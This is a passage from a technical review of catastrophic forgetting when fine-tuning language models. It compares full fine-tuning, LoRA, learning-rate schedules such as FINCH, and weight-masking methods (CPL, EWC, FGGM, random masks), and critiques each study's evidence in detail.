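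The 360M model is better evidence, because full fine-tuning lowered all four of its scores and LoRA raised all four. If its OrcaMath test also had about 500 questions, LoRA's 5.6-point lead over full fine-tuning is probably real, while full fine-tuning's 2.3-point drop below the untuned model may not be. But some of this model's scores can't come from tests of the sizes given above, since no whole number of right answers out of 300 rounds to 3.5%, and none out of 500 gives 11.5%. Gemma-2B has the same problem, so either these two models were given different tests or the published scores contain errors.

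Nair and Tao report one score for each combination and mention no repeat runs with different random seeds. A second run would shuffle the training data differently, which alone could change the number of correct answers by a few.

The most dramatic result is Qwen's drop from 2.3% to 0% on SVAMP. Nair and Tao call this "alignment collapse" and suggest that full fine-tuning overwrote the model's safety and robustness training. The drop from seven right answers to none is unlikely to be chance, but LoRA also reduced the number to three. The untuned score is suspiciously low too, because SVAMP problems are mostly one-step arithmetic, such as how many of 23 chocolates are milk if 12 are dark, and a model that solves 36% of GSM8K should solve far more than 2% of them. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so these scores probably reflect the format of the answers more than arithmetic, and they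 don't measure safety.

### The capacity explanation

Nair and Tao argue that a small model has no spare capacity. A large model has redundant parameters that can take on a new task, whereas a small one needs nearly all of its parameters for what it already knows, so training overwrites something useful. On this account LoRA is safer because it keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. They support this with an upper limit on how far LoRA can move a weight matrix:

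‖W − W₀‖ ≤ (α/r) ‖B‖ ‖A‖

Here ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix, and α/r is a constant, equal to 4 in these runs. The inequality holds for B and A of any size, so it guarantees that W stays near W₀ only if training happens to keep B and A small.

The experiment varies model size, as a test of this idea should, but the models also differ in many other ways. The five models come from four families with different pre-training data, and only the two SmolLM2 models share a family. Nair and Tao did not measure how much free capacity each model had. All four tests were on maths, so they can't show whether the models forgot general knowledge.

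One of the paper's own measurements counts against this explanation. On the 135M model, the training loss levelled off at about 0.82 under full fine-tuning, compared with 0.74 under LoRA. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can, because it can add the same BA to W₀. It therefore has at least as much capacity for the new task, and its higher training loss means that the training procedure failed to find better weights that it could have reached.

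They also point to larger gradients under full fine-tuning as a sign of instability. For Qwen, the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, was 1.7 to 2.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for LoRA. But full fine-tuning trains about 100 times as many parameters, which would make the norm about ten times larger even if individual gradients were the same size. OLMo-1B had even higher norms under full fine-tuning, 2.5 to 5.0, yet it scored better than it did with LoRA on three of the four tests.

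Capacity may still matter at 135 million parameters. Siboni and Rostami found that training on critiques caused about the same harm in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but they used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning and tested no model this small.

### Learning rate and length of training

The main rival explanation is that the learning rate was wrong, the training was too short, or both. Results from larger models show how much the learning rate can matter. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned three models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 questions that ask for a clinical score or similar result from a patient note. They trained for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on MedCalc. They measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school maths and (except for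 Gemma) coding.

| Model | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1% | 55.9% | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| Average | 55.8% | 53.4% | 38.1% | 69.2% |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the score on the new task by 2.4 points but preserved 31 points of general ability. The data and models were the same, so most of the damage at the higher rate was avoidable. Lin and colleagues note that many earlier reports of severe forgetting used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

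They also derive a limit on the damage. Suppose fine-tuning must improve the loss on the new data by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on old data is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the formula leaves room for some forgetting at any learning rate. The constants are larger when the training text contains many tokens that the model considers unlikely. This fits a result on a shopping dataset, where models tolerated a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ when they trained on bare labels but not when they also trained on written reasoning.

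A low learning rate can leave a model worse at the new task if training stops too soon. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on facts about invented authors, on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language with little pre-training text. Across the six combinations of model and task, a low fixed rate sharply reduced forgetting but scored 3 to 18 points lower on the new task than ordinary full fine-tuning.

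Training length may partly explain why the two results differ. Prashant and colleagues stopped after at most five passes, while Lin and colleagues' Gemma3-4B, trained at the lower learning rate, did best on MedCalc after about twelve. Prashant and colleagues also chose their small rate to keep forgetting under two points, rather than to learn the task as well as possible. Some of their small-rate models may have needed more training, though neither group tested this.

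Their own method, called FINCH, varies the rate during training. In one step, the model's log-probabilities on old text change by at most roughly the learning rate η times the size of the gradient. The size of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the current training loss L. The rise in loss on old text from that step is therefore at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

with constants C₁ and C₂. To hold the leading term steady, FINCH sets η = κ/√L, where κ is a constant that the developer tunes. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. The model takes small steps early on, when the new data is most unfamiliar, and larger ones later. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser, so the evidence for FINCH is mainly the measured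 scores.

For the invented authors, accuracy and the average change on four general benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B general change | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Full, ordinary schedule | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Full, small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Full, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |
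| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |

FINCH matched ordinary full fine-tuning on the new facts, with almost none of the loss in general performance. Across all six combinations, the changes in general performance added up to −3.9 points, compared with −61.9 for the ordinary schedule. Prashant and colleagues also tried capping the gradient norm, a more direct remedy for the spikes that Nair and Tao describe. A cap a hundred times tighter than usual barely changed learning or forgetting, and much tighter caps mostly prevented the model from learning.

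These experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their best learning rates do not carry over to SmolLM2-135M. Nair and Tao's rate for full fine-tuning was 20 times the lower one in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but they trained for about 150 steps, while Lin and colleagues trained for as many as 12,600. At 10⁻⁶, 150 steps would hardly have changed the model. It is unclear whether Nair and Tao's rate was too high or too low. The high training loss suggests that the 135M model learned too little, but the model also began to repeat sentences over and over, which suggests that training damaged it.

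A search over learning rates and training lengths on the 135M model would distinguish between the two explanations. If, under some setting, full fine-tuning taught the model the new problems as well as LoRA does and preserved its old abilities, the choice of settings would be the cause. If every setting that taught the model the new problems also damaged its old abilities, and larger models in the same family did not show this damage, the capacity explanation would be much stronger.

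### Comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA fairly

Full fine-tuning and LoRA need different learning rates, so comparing them fairly requires a separate search for each. Lin and colleagues ran LoRA at the rates that suited full fine-tuning, and it hardly learned the task. At the lower rate, LoRA averaged 18.1% on MedCalc, while full fine-tuning reached 53.4%. That result is weak evidence of how LoRA performs at a suitable rate. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, cites 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

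Even two LoRAs can need different learning rates if they train different numbers of parameters. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) compares LoRAs placed in different groups of layers. For each placement, it tries five rates between 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ and selects the one with the lowest validation loss before anyone looks at test scores. Selecting on the test set would favour whichever method had more tries.

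Prashant and colleagues searched for learning rates separately for each method, trying six for full fine-tuning and four much higher ones for LoRA. LoRA then came within 1.5 points of ordinary full fine-tuning on the new task in four of the six combinations. In the other two, both on the chemistry questions, it trailed by 2.5 and 10.8 points. The LoRA rates were a factor of ten apart, so a finer search might narrow those gaps.

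A comparison also needs to report both accuracy on the new task and what the model lost, because either alone would be misleading. In one example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. Across that study, general scores fell by 33.2 points on average.

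The losses are easiest to compare between methods that learned the new task about equally well. On the invented authors, full fine-tuning at a small fixed learning rate lost far less general ability than LoRA, but it also learned far fewer of the facts, so the smaller loss does not make it the better method. LoRA, FINCH and ordinary full fine-tuning scored within about two points of each other on the new facts. Qwen lost 9.6 points of general ability with ordinary full fine-tuning, 7.4 with LoRA, and none with FINCH, which also trains every weight.

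## Freezing parameters on which two tasks conflict

Low learning rates and FINCH reduce forgetting by shrinking the updates to every weight. An update mask can instead freeze only selected weights. Even a training step that harms an old task usually moves some weights in directions that help it, so freezing only the rest could prevent the harm while the model keeps learning. Choosing which weights to freeze requires estimating how each weight's movement affects the old task.

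### The first-order formula

Let g be the gradient of the old task's loss and h the gradient of the new task's loss, with one entry per weight. A step of plain gradient descent on the new task, with learning rate η, changes weight j by −ηhⱼ. If the step is small, its effect on the old loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved, added up over all weights:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + gₙhₙ)

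This is a first-order approximation, which treats each slope as constant along the step. If gⱼ and hⱼ have the same sign, their product is positive and moving weight j lowers both losses. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the movement adds to forgetting. For the new task's own loss, h replaces g, so the product becomes hⱼ², which is never negative, and every weight contributes to progress.

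The following example has three weights and η = 0.1:

| Weight | Old gradient | New gradient | Product | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | +0.05 | −0.60 |

The full step raises the old loss by 0.05. With weights 2 and 3 frozen because their products are negative, the step lowers the old loss by 0.2. But it then lowers the new loss by only 0.1 instead of 0.6, because most of that reduction came from weight 2.

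Projection methods use the same two gradients but keep every weight trainable. They subtract from h its component along g, which here leaves an adjusted gradient of about (1.19, 1.90, −0.95). To first order, the old loss stays the same and the new loss falls by 0.595, almost as much as in the full step. Judged by this one step, masking sacrifices much of the learning on the new task for an improvement on the old task that the developer may not need.

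### Collaborative Parameter Learning

Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL), a training rule from January 2026, applies this mask to language models. The model first answers a set of multiple-choice questions. CPL treats the questions the model gets right as the old task and the ones it gets wrong as the new task. In a sample from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 877 questions right and 678 wrong. CPL then computes the gradient of the loss on each group, multiplies the two gradients weight by weight, and freezes every weight whose product is negative.

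CPL therefore needs the old data, or at least a sample of it, and computing the extra gradient makes it slower than ordinary fine-tuning. It uses less memory than projection because the mask depends only on signs, so CPL can store one byte per weight instead of four.

Its developers found that 50% to 75% of weights conflicted. The lower end of that range could arise by chance, since two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half of all weights. The proportion is also a poor measure of the amount of harm, which depends on the size of the gradient products.

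They compared CPL with seven other methods. EWC and MAS penalise changes to weights that matter for the old task. MoFO updates only the weights with the largest momentum, which is a running average of recent gradients. WSC consolidates weights during training. GPM, OGD and A-GEM are projection methods. Each cell in the table below gives the number of new questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B learned in 25 passes through the data, followed by the number of old questions it forgot.

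| Method | MMLU | MedQA (medicine) | ARC-C (science) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 168 / 188 | 191 / 264 | 104 / 88 | 86 / 163 |
| EWC | 164 / 178 | 165 / 209 | 87 / 163 | 97 / 70 |
| MAS | 167 / 200 | 184 / 259 | 104 / 80 | 86 / 161 |
| MoFO | 167 / 178 | 193 / 268 | 103 / 92 | 87 / 165 |
| WSC | 115 / 97 | 113 / 116 | 76 / 44 | 68 / 96 |
| GPM | 165 / 153 | 190 / 257 | 102 / 73 | 83 / 120 |
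| OGD | 128 / 6 | 142 / 1 | 110 / 3 | 84 / 1 |
| A-GEM | 129 / 4 | 155 / 1 | 110 / 3 | 84 / 1 |
| CPL | 168 / 0 | 193 / 0 | 163 / 0 | 147 / 0 |

Only OGD and A-GEM came close to forgetting as little as CPL, and CPL's developers report that it learned 20.2% to 48.2% more questions than those two. The counts in the table give a wider range, from 25% more than A-GEM on MedQA to 75% more than either method on CSQA.

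The first-order formula does not predict this advantage. In the three-weight example, projection produced far more progress on the new task than the mask did. On ARC-C and CSQA, models even learned more with CPL than with full fine-tuning, although freezing a weight can only reduce first-order progress. The developers point out that projection makes the step neutral for the old task, whereas CPL keeps the weight changes that help both tasks. That would explain why CPL protects old answers better, but not why models learn faster with it. The learning rates may have differed, or keeping old skills may help a model answer the new questions.

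CPL's advantage in learning also depends on the optimiser. The comparison used plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate, and even full fine-tuning learned only 25% to 32% of the new questions. With Adam, which most fine-tuning uses in some form, full fine-tuning and CPL both learned about 95% of the new MMLU questions. Full fine-tuning forgot 203 old questions and CPL again forgot none, so CPL does not rely on slow learning to prevent forgetting.

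### How a mostly frozen model can still learn

Freezing two of the three weights in the example eliminated five-sixths of the progress, but a language model has far more weights than it needs for a small task. A quarter of Qwen2.5-1.5B is about 375 million weights. The four datasets combined had 1,978 new questions. CPL learned 1,893 of them and forgot none of the old questions, while full fine-tuning learned 1,878 and forgot 92% of the old ones.

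If the squared gradients are spread evenly over the weights, freezing three-quarters of the weights cuts each step's progress to a quarter. Training for more steps can make up for this if the unfrozen weights can represent the new answers. The developers' learning curves show no noticeable slowdown.

The set of weights that can be trained without harm also changes as the model learns, and training on one dataset can enlarge this set for others. After training on MMLU, the number of weights that could be trained further on MMLU had fallen by 12%, but the number that could be trained on the other three datasets had risen by 13% to 21%.

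The zeros in the table are a best case, because the developers measured forgetting on the same old questions they used to compute the mask. When they used about half of the old questions for the mask and tested on the rest, the model forgot 46 MMLU answers with CPL, compared with 110 with full fine-tuning. Replay, which mixes old questions into the training data, is the most natural comparison because it needs the same old data. With replay, the model forgot 61 answers and learned fewer new questions than with CPL on all four datasets.

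The new learning was mostly memorisation. In another test, the developers held out some of the new questions, all of which the untuned model had answered wrongly. CPL got 9.5% of the unseen MMLU questions right, and full fine-tuning got 7.3%. These results support CPL more as a way to correct specific answers than as a way to teach a subject. None of the seven baselines was a random mask of the same size. That comparison matters because a gradient-chosen mask did worse than a random one in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026).

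### Freezing the components that two tasks share

A coarser approach is to freeze whole parts of the network that both tasks use. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* finds them with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, into another. To score edges for sentiment classification, the researchers took reviews such as "a sometimes tedious film" and made a corrupted copy of each, with a placeholder instead of "tedious". The score of an edge is

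| average of (gradient of the answer margin) · (clean activation − corrupted activation) |

where the answer margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. The gradient is taken at the component that receives the signal. This is again slope times change, applied to activations instead of weights. It estimates how far the margin would move if the corrupted signal came through that edge, without a separate run of the model for each edge.

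They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and tested them by sending corrupted signals through them. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The scores therefore pick out edges that matter, although corrupting 400 random edges also does severe damage.

The study used six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English–French translation. Pairing each dataset with the four from the other two types gives the 24 pairs. The researchers fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Llama-2-7B. Training on one task generally lowered performance on the other. The correlation between this drop and the overlap in top edges was 0.5 for GPT-2 Small and positive for the other three models.

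The evidence for this correlation is weaker than it sounds. If all the individual changes published for GPT-2 Small are losses, the correlation is near zero, so either some are gains or the published numbers are inconsistent. On Llama-3.2-1B, the choice of training task mattered far more than overlap. After training on sentiment, performance on the other types of task changed by 81% on average, compared with 11% after training on question answering or translation, though average overlap was similar in the two groups (29% and 28%). A model that has learned to reply with a sentiment label will do badly at translation regardless of which edges the two tasks share.

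Tasks can also overlap when training on one improves the other. Training Llama-3.2-1B on SQuAD nearly tripled its score on CoQA, and these two question-answering datasets shared 31% of their top edges. Training it on Yelp reviews, which had the same overlap with CoQA, changed the CoQA score by 53%, apparently downwards. Attribution scores are absolute values, so they show that both tasks depend on a component but not whether changing it in the same direction would help both. In the three-weight example, weight 1 matters to both tasks, and training on the new task improves it for both. Freezing only weight 1, because it is shared, would raise the loss on the old task by 0.25 instead of 0.05.

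Freezing the shared components improved performance on the second task in all nine cases tested on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. The gains relative to ordinary full fine-tuning ranged from 2% to 84%, with a median of 44%.

These percentages do not measure how much of the loss freezing recovered. If fine-tuning had cut a score from 50 to 10, an 84% gain would bring it to 18.4, about a fifth of the way back. The 84% comes from a Qwen2 model that was fine-tuned on question answering and then tested on translation. Without freezing, its scores on such task pairs fell by 31% to 42%, so an 84% gain would lift it above the untuned model, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the recovery as partial.

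They report neither a random control nor the score on the task being trained, so the frozen models may have forgotten less only because they learned less. This is plausible because *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds, across many choices of trainable weights, that forgetting rises with the number of new facts the model learns. The objection applies less to CPL, which learned at least as many questions as full fine-tuning.

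### Curvature and stored gradients

The first-order formula can miss forgetting altogether. Suppose the old loss is at a minimum, so that every entry of g is zero. All the products are then zero, no weight appears to conflict, and the formula predicts no change. But if the old loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 10 in each of the three weights, the step (−0.1, −0.2, 0.1) raises it by

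½ × 10 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3

This second-order term grows with the square of the step, so halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that it dominates in practice, because long pre-training leaves the gradient of the pre-training loss small. Forgetting then depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In support, they found that a final phase of pre-training that favours flatter regions of the loss reduced forgetting by 31% in a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on maths.

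For single steps on a narrower old task, slopes seem to explain most of the damage. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained small models on sentiment classification and then on news topics. In 17 of 19 sampled steps that caused a large increase in the old loss, the first-order term, which is the change predicted from the slope, accounted for most of the increase. In a supporting experiment, however, one step raised the old loss by 0.29 when the predicted change was a decrease of 0.13.

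The formula needs a correction for Adam, whose steps combine the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. Ruscio and colleagues measured how each part affected the total probability that the model gave to the old task's answers. In all 13 runs analysed step by step, the earlier gradients lowered that probability on balance, while the current gradient raised it. In one run on Qwen3-0.6B, to first order, the earlier gradients added 11.2 to the old task's loss and the current gradient subtracted 2.7.

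A mask based only on the current new-task gradient could therefore freeze the wrong weights. CPL's version for Adam avoids this by multiplying the old gradient by the update Adam is about to make.

### Predictions over a whole training run

Errors that are negligible in one step can add up over a training run, and the slopes change as the weights move. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) measured how quickly these two effects make predictions unreliable. Su and Zhang trained LoRAs on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked up to 64 facts that each model already knew. For each fact they recorded the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest of three alternatives. The model has forgotten a fact when its margin falls below zero.

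A first-order model of the run, built by nudging the weights slightly in eight directions and measuring the effect on each margin, predicted the effects of new nudges very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at a low learning rate. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting and the course of training failed on new data. One of them concerned a statistic meant to rank facts by the size of the prediction error. Its rank correlation with the actual errors fell from 0.64 on the original data to 0.08 on new facts.

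The nudges were much smaller than the changes that cause forgetting. Su and Zhang checked the model's accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B up to a distance of 0.08 from the starting weights, in the eight directions they used. Forgetting a typical fact requires moving the weights by about 1.4, about 18 times as far. Random variation between training batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run leaves the region in which the model was accurate. These runs used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

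First-order predictions still worked for some facts, and Su and Zhang could identify these before the test runs by comparing two numbers. The first, a, is the distance between a fact's margin and the forgetting threshold at the closest point of a trial run. The second, R, is an upper estimate of how far the margin could shift because the slopes change during the run. They then calculated an upper limit on each fact's probability of being forgotten, assuming that the slopes stay constant. The models forgot 34 facts clearly more often than this limit, and R was at least as large as a for all 34. When R was smaller than a, the models forgot no facts in nearly 45,000 trials, each of which followed one fact through one run.

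That condition held for only 31% of the facts they assessed, and most of the others survived too, so a large R signals a risk of forgetting but doesn't mean the fact will be forgotten. They noticed the pattern after seeing part of the data. Their later confirmatory tests agreed with it but included only three facts that exceeded the limit.

The product of the old and new gradients predicts forgetting even less well in longer runs of full fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-1B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on individual passages from its pre-training data. The gradient product had a correlation of only 0.06 with this rise, and the correlation was −0.003 when the total change in the weights replaced the new gradient.

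However, a simple statistical model with three factors explained at least 69% of the variation in forgetting across tasks and passages. Jin and Ren could therefore predict which passages a model would forget after training on a new task. They tested the trained model on a few passages and looked up which earlier tasks had led to forgetting of the same ones. The prediction needs no gradients, but it does not identify which weights to freeze.

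The approximation's failure over long runs matters less if the mask is updated during training. CPL's rule uses gradients at the current weights, so the approximation only has to hold until they are next computed. A mask chosen once at the start, like the set of shared components in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, has to remain suitable for the whole run, even after the original gradients no longer apply.

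## Gradient-chosen masks compared with random masks

Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL) compares the gradients of an old and a new task to decide which weights to freeze. Simpler methods score the weights on a single dataset. The scoring is worth doing only if the resulting mask works better than a random one. Models trained with chosen masks usually learn a new task better than models trained with random masks, at least when both use the same learning rate. However, in a closely matched comparison from October 2026, the model trained with a random mask forgot less.

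### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

Many methods rank weights by their Fisher information. For a weight θᵢ, this is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Suppose a model has finished learning a task. On two examples, one weight has gradients of +3 and −3, and another has +1 and −1. Each pair averages to zero, so the first-order formula gives zero harm for moving either weight. Squaring before averaging gives Fisher values of 9 and 1. Near a minimum, Fᵢ approximates the second derivative of the loss, so moving a weight by a distance d raises the loss by about ½Fᵢd². For a move of 0.1, the increase is about 0.045 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second.

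Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the baselines in the tests of CPL, uses these values to protect an old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained on the new task's loss plus a penalty:

new loss + sum over weights of (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value. For the same amount of change, the pull is strongest on the weights that mattered most to the old task.

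Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network on several versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed random order. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much more of its accuracy on the first version, but kept it from learning the second properly. When the penalty on each weight was scaled by its Fisher information, an estimate of its importance to the earlier versions, the network learned the second version and stayed accurate on the first. In this experiment, it therefore mattered which weights were protected most.

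FISH Mask (2021) uses the scores for the opposite purpose, training the weights with the highest Fisher values and freezing the rest. Optimisers such as Adam already keep a running average of squared gradients, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that this average ranks weights about as well as the Fisher values do. The ranking may therefore require almost no extra computation once training is under way.

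### Fisher-Guided Gradient Masking

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FGGM*, proposed a Fisher mask for models that learn a series of tasks. FGGM stands for Fisher-Guided Gradient Masking. It needs no data from earlier tasks, and it repeats four steps for each new one:

1. Compute the Fisher value of every weight on the new task's training data.
2. Add up the values along each row of a weight matrix, so that all the weights feeding the same output share one score.
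3. Mark the highest-scoring 30% as trainable.
4. Train on the new task, setting the gradients of all other weights to zero.

The second step can change which weights the method selects. If one row has Fisher values of 4, 0 and 1 and another has 2, 2 and 2, the second row ranks higher because its total is 6 rather than 5, although the first row contains the largest single value. The 30% in the third step follows the paper's description. The paper's formula, read literally, would train 70%, but the results fit the description better.

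Tan and colleagues tested FGGM with Qwen2-1.5B on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks learned in sequence, including stance detection, meeting summaries, Python code and German text simplification. The general score below averages six standard benchmarks, and the TRACE score averages the tasks learned so far. MIGU is an earlier method that trains the weights with the largest outputs.

| Method | General score | TRACE score |
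|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Replay | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| MIGU, 70% frozen | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| FGGM, 50% frozen | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| FGGM, 70% frozen | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| FGGM, 90% frozen | 57.7 | 40.1 |

With half the weights frozen, FGGM beat full fine-tuning on both scores. Freezing more weights raised the general score and lowered the TRACE score, as one would expect from any mask. FGGM's general scores are also higher than the untuned model's, so they reflect some improvement as well as less forgetting.

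There is some evidence that the choice of weights matters. Summing Fisher values by column instead of by row lowered the general score by 2.6 points and the TRACE score by 2.9. With the same share of weights frozen, FGGM also beat MIGU by about 2 points on both scores in a 7-billion-parameter model. But Tan and colleagues did not test a random mask, so a random 30% might have done as well as the highest-scoring 30%.

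### Why LoRA's matrix A starts with zero scores

*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (October 2026), by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, did include random masks. They applied the masks to the trainable part of a LoRA, after correcting a flaw in the obvious comparison.

A LoRA layer uses W = W₀ + BA, up to a constant factor. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the chain rule gives

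gradient for A = BᵀG

gradient for B = GAᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Training starts with B = 0, so the gradient for A is zero, whatever the data. This makes sense because changing A has no effect on the product BA while B is zero. A itself starts with random values, so B has a gradient from the first step. With single numbers, if A = 0.5, B = 0 and G = 2, the gradient is 0 for A and 1 for B. After one training step B is no longer zero, and A begins to receive a gradient too.

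A gradient mask made before training selects only weights in B, while a random mask selects from both matrices. In the LoRA that Sun and colleagues used, B held 55% of the trainable weights. A gradient mask covering 10% of the LoRA trained about 18% of B and none of A, while a random mask of the same size trained about 10% of each. Any difference in forgetting between the two could come from the gradient scores or from which matrix the trained weights were in.

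This flaw affects only scores computed while B is zero. It doesn't affect FGGM, which masks the model's own weights, or LoRA variants that start with a non-zero B.

### A random mask that forgot less

To isolate the effect of the scores, Sun and colleagues drew both masks from B and trained 1,651,508 weights in each, or 10% of B. One mask contained the weights with the largest average absolute gradient on 64 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the other contained randomly chosen weights. They kept each mask fixed while they trained Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in order: code, medical exam questions, legal questions, maths problems and creative writing. Each task had 500 training examples, and they repeated the sequence with seven random seeds.

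They measured forgetting by loss-based backward transfer. For each of the first four tasks, this takes the loss at the end of the sequence and subtracts the loss just after the model learned that task:

backward transfer = average over tasks 1 to 4 of (final loss − loss just after learning)

The random mask led to less forgetting than the gradient mask with every seed. Forgetting averaged 0.294 with the random mask and 0.449 with the gradient mask. A repeat on different hardware gave almost the same gap, 0.152 instead of 0.155.

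The medical task accounts for 80% of the gap. Its loss rose by 1.00 with the random mask and 1.49 with the gradient mask. The random mask did better by 0.08 on maths and 0.05 on code, and the two masks did not differ reliably on the legal task. Without the medical task, the average gap would be about 0.04.

Backward transfer also counts against a mask that learns well, because a lower starting loss leaves more room for the loss to rise. The gradient mask fitted every task better at first, with all seven seeds. Averaging the per-seed losses on the first four tasks gives:

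| Mask | Loss just after learning | Final loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.592 | 1.886 | 0.294 |
| Gradient | 1.518 | 1.967 | 0.449 |

Nearly half of the gap, 0.074, comes from the gradient mask's better start. The other 0.081 is a real disadvantage at the end of the sequence, but it is less certain. It appeared with six of the seven seeds, and leaving out any one of three of those seeds makes it statistically insignificant. The random mask fitted the fifth task, creative writing, slightly worse than the gradient mask did, but its average final loss over all five tasks was lower, at 1.93 against 1.99.

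The gradient mask's lower loss did not clearly lead to more correct answers. The researchers could measure accuracy reliably only on the medical and legal questions, where the gradient mask retained 0.94 percentage points more accuracy than the random mask. The 95% interval runs from 2.91 points in favour of the random mask to 4.80 in favour of the gradient mask. The researchers had decided in advance to call the random mask no worse only if the interval excluded a 4-point disadvantage, which it did not. The loss and accuracy results are compatible because loss can rise without changing which option the model ranks first. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about twenty seeds.

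The matched design reversed the result on Phi-2, a model from a different family. In the flawed comparison, the model forgot less with the gradient mask than with the random mask, with a backward transfer of 0.158 against 0.183. In the matched comparison, it forgot much less with the random mask, 0.043 against 0.158, and the random mask did better with all four seeds. The two comparisons applied LoRA to slightly different layers, so the flaw may not explain the entire reversal.

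Task order may matter more than the choice of mask. In a single run with the order reversed, backward transfer fell to about 0.11 for every masking method tested, and the methods differed by only about 0.01.

### Learning speed and forgetting

The gradient mask may have forgotten more simply because it changed the model faster. The experiment used AdamW, which moves every trained weight by a roughly similar distance per step. To first order, the loss on the training data then falls by about

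η × (sum of the absolute gradients of the trained weights)

where η is the learning rate. A mask made of the weights with the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible, so each step has a bigger effect. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for both masks. With a lower rate, the gradient mask might have learned as little as the random one and forgotten as little too.

An experiment on reinforcement learning shows how large this difference in speed can be. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. They computed the Fisher values on answers that the model itself generated. Such values limit how large a weight's average gradient g can be:

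|gᵢ| ≤ S√Fᵢ

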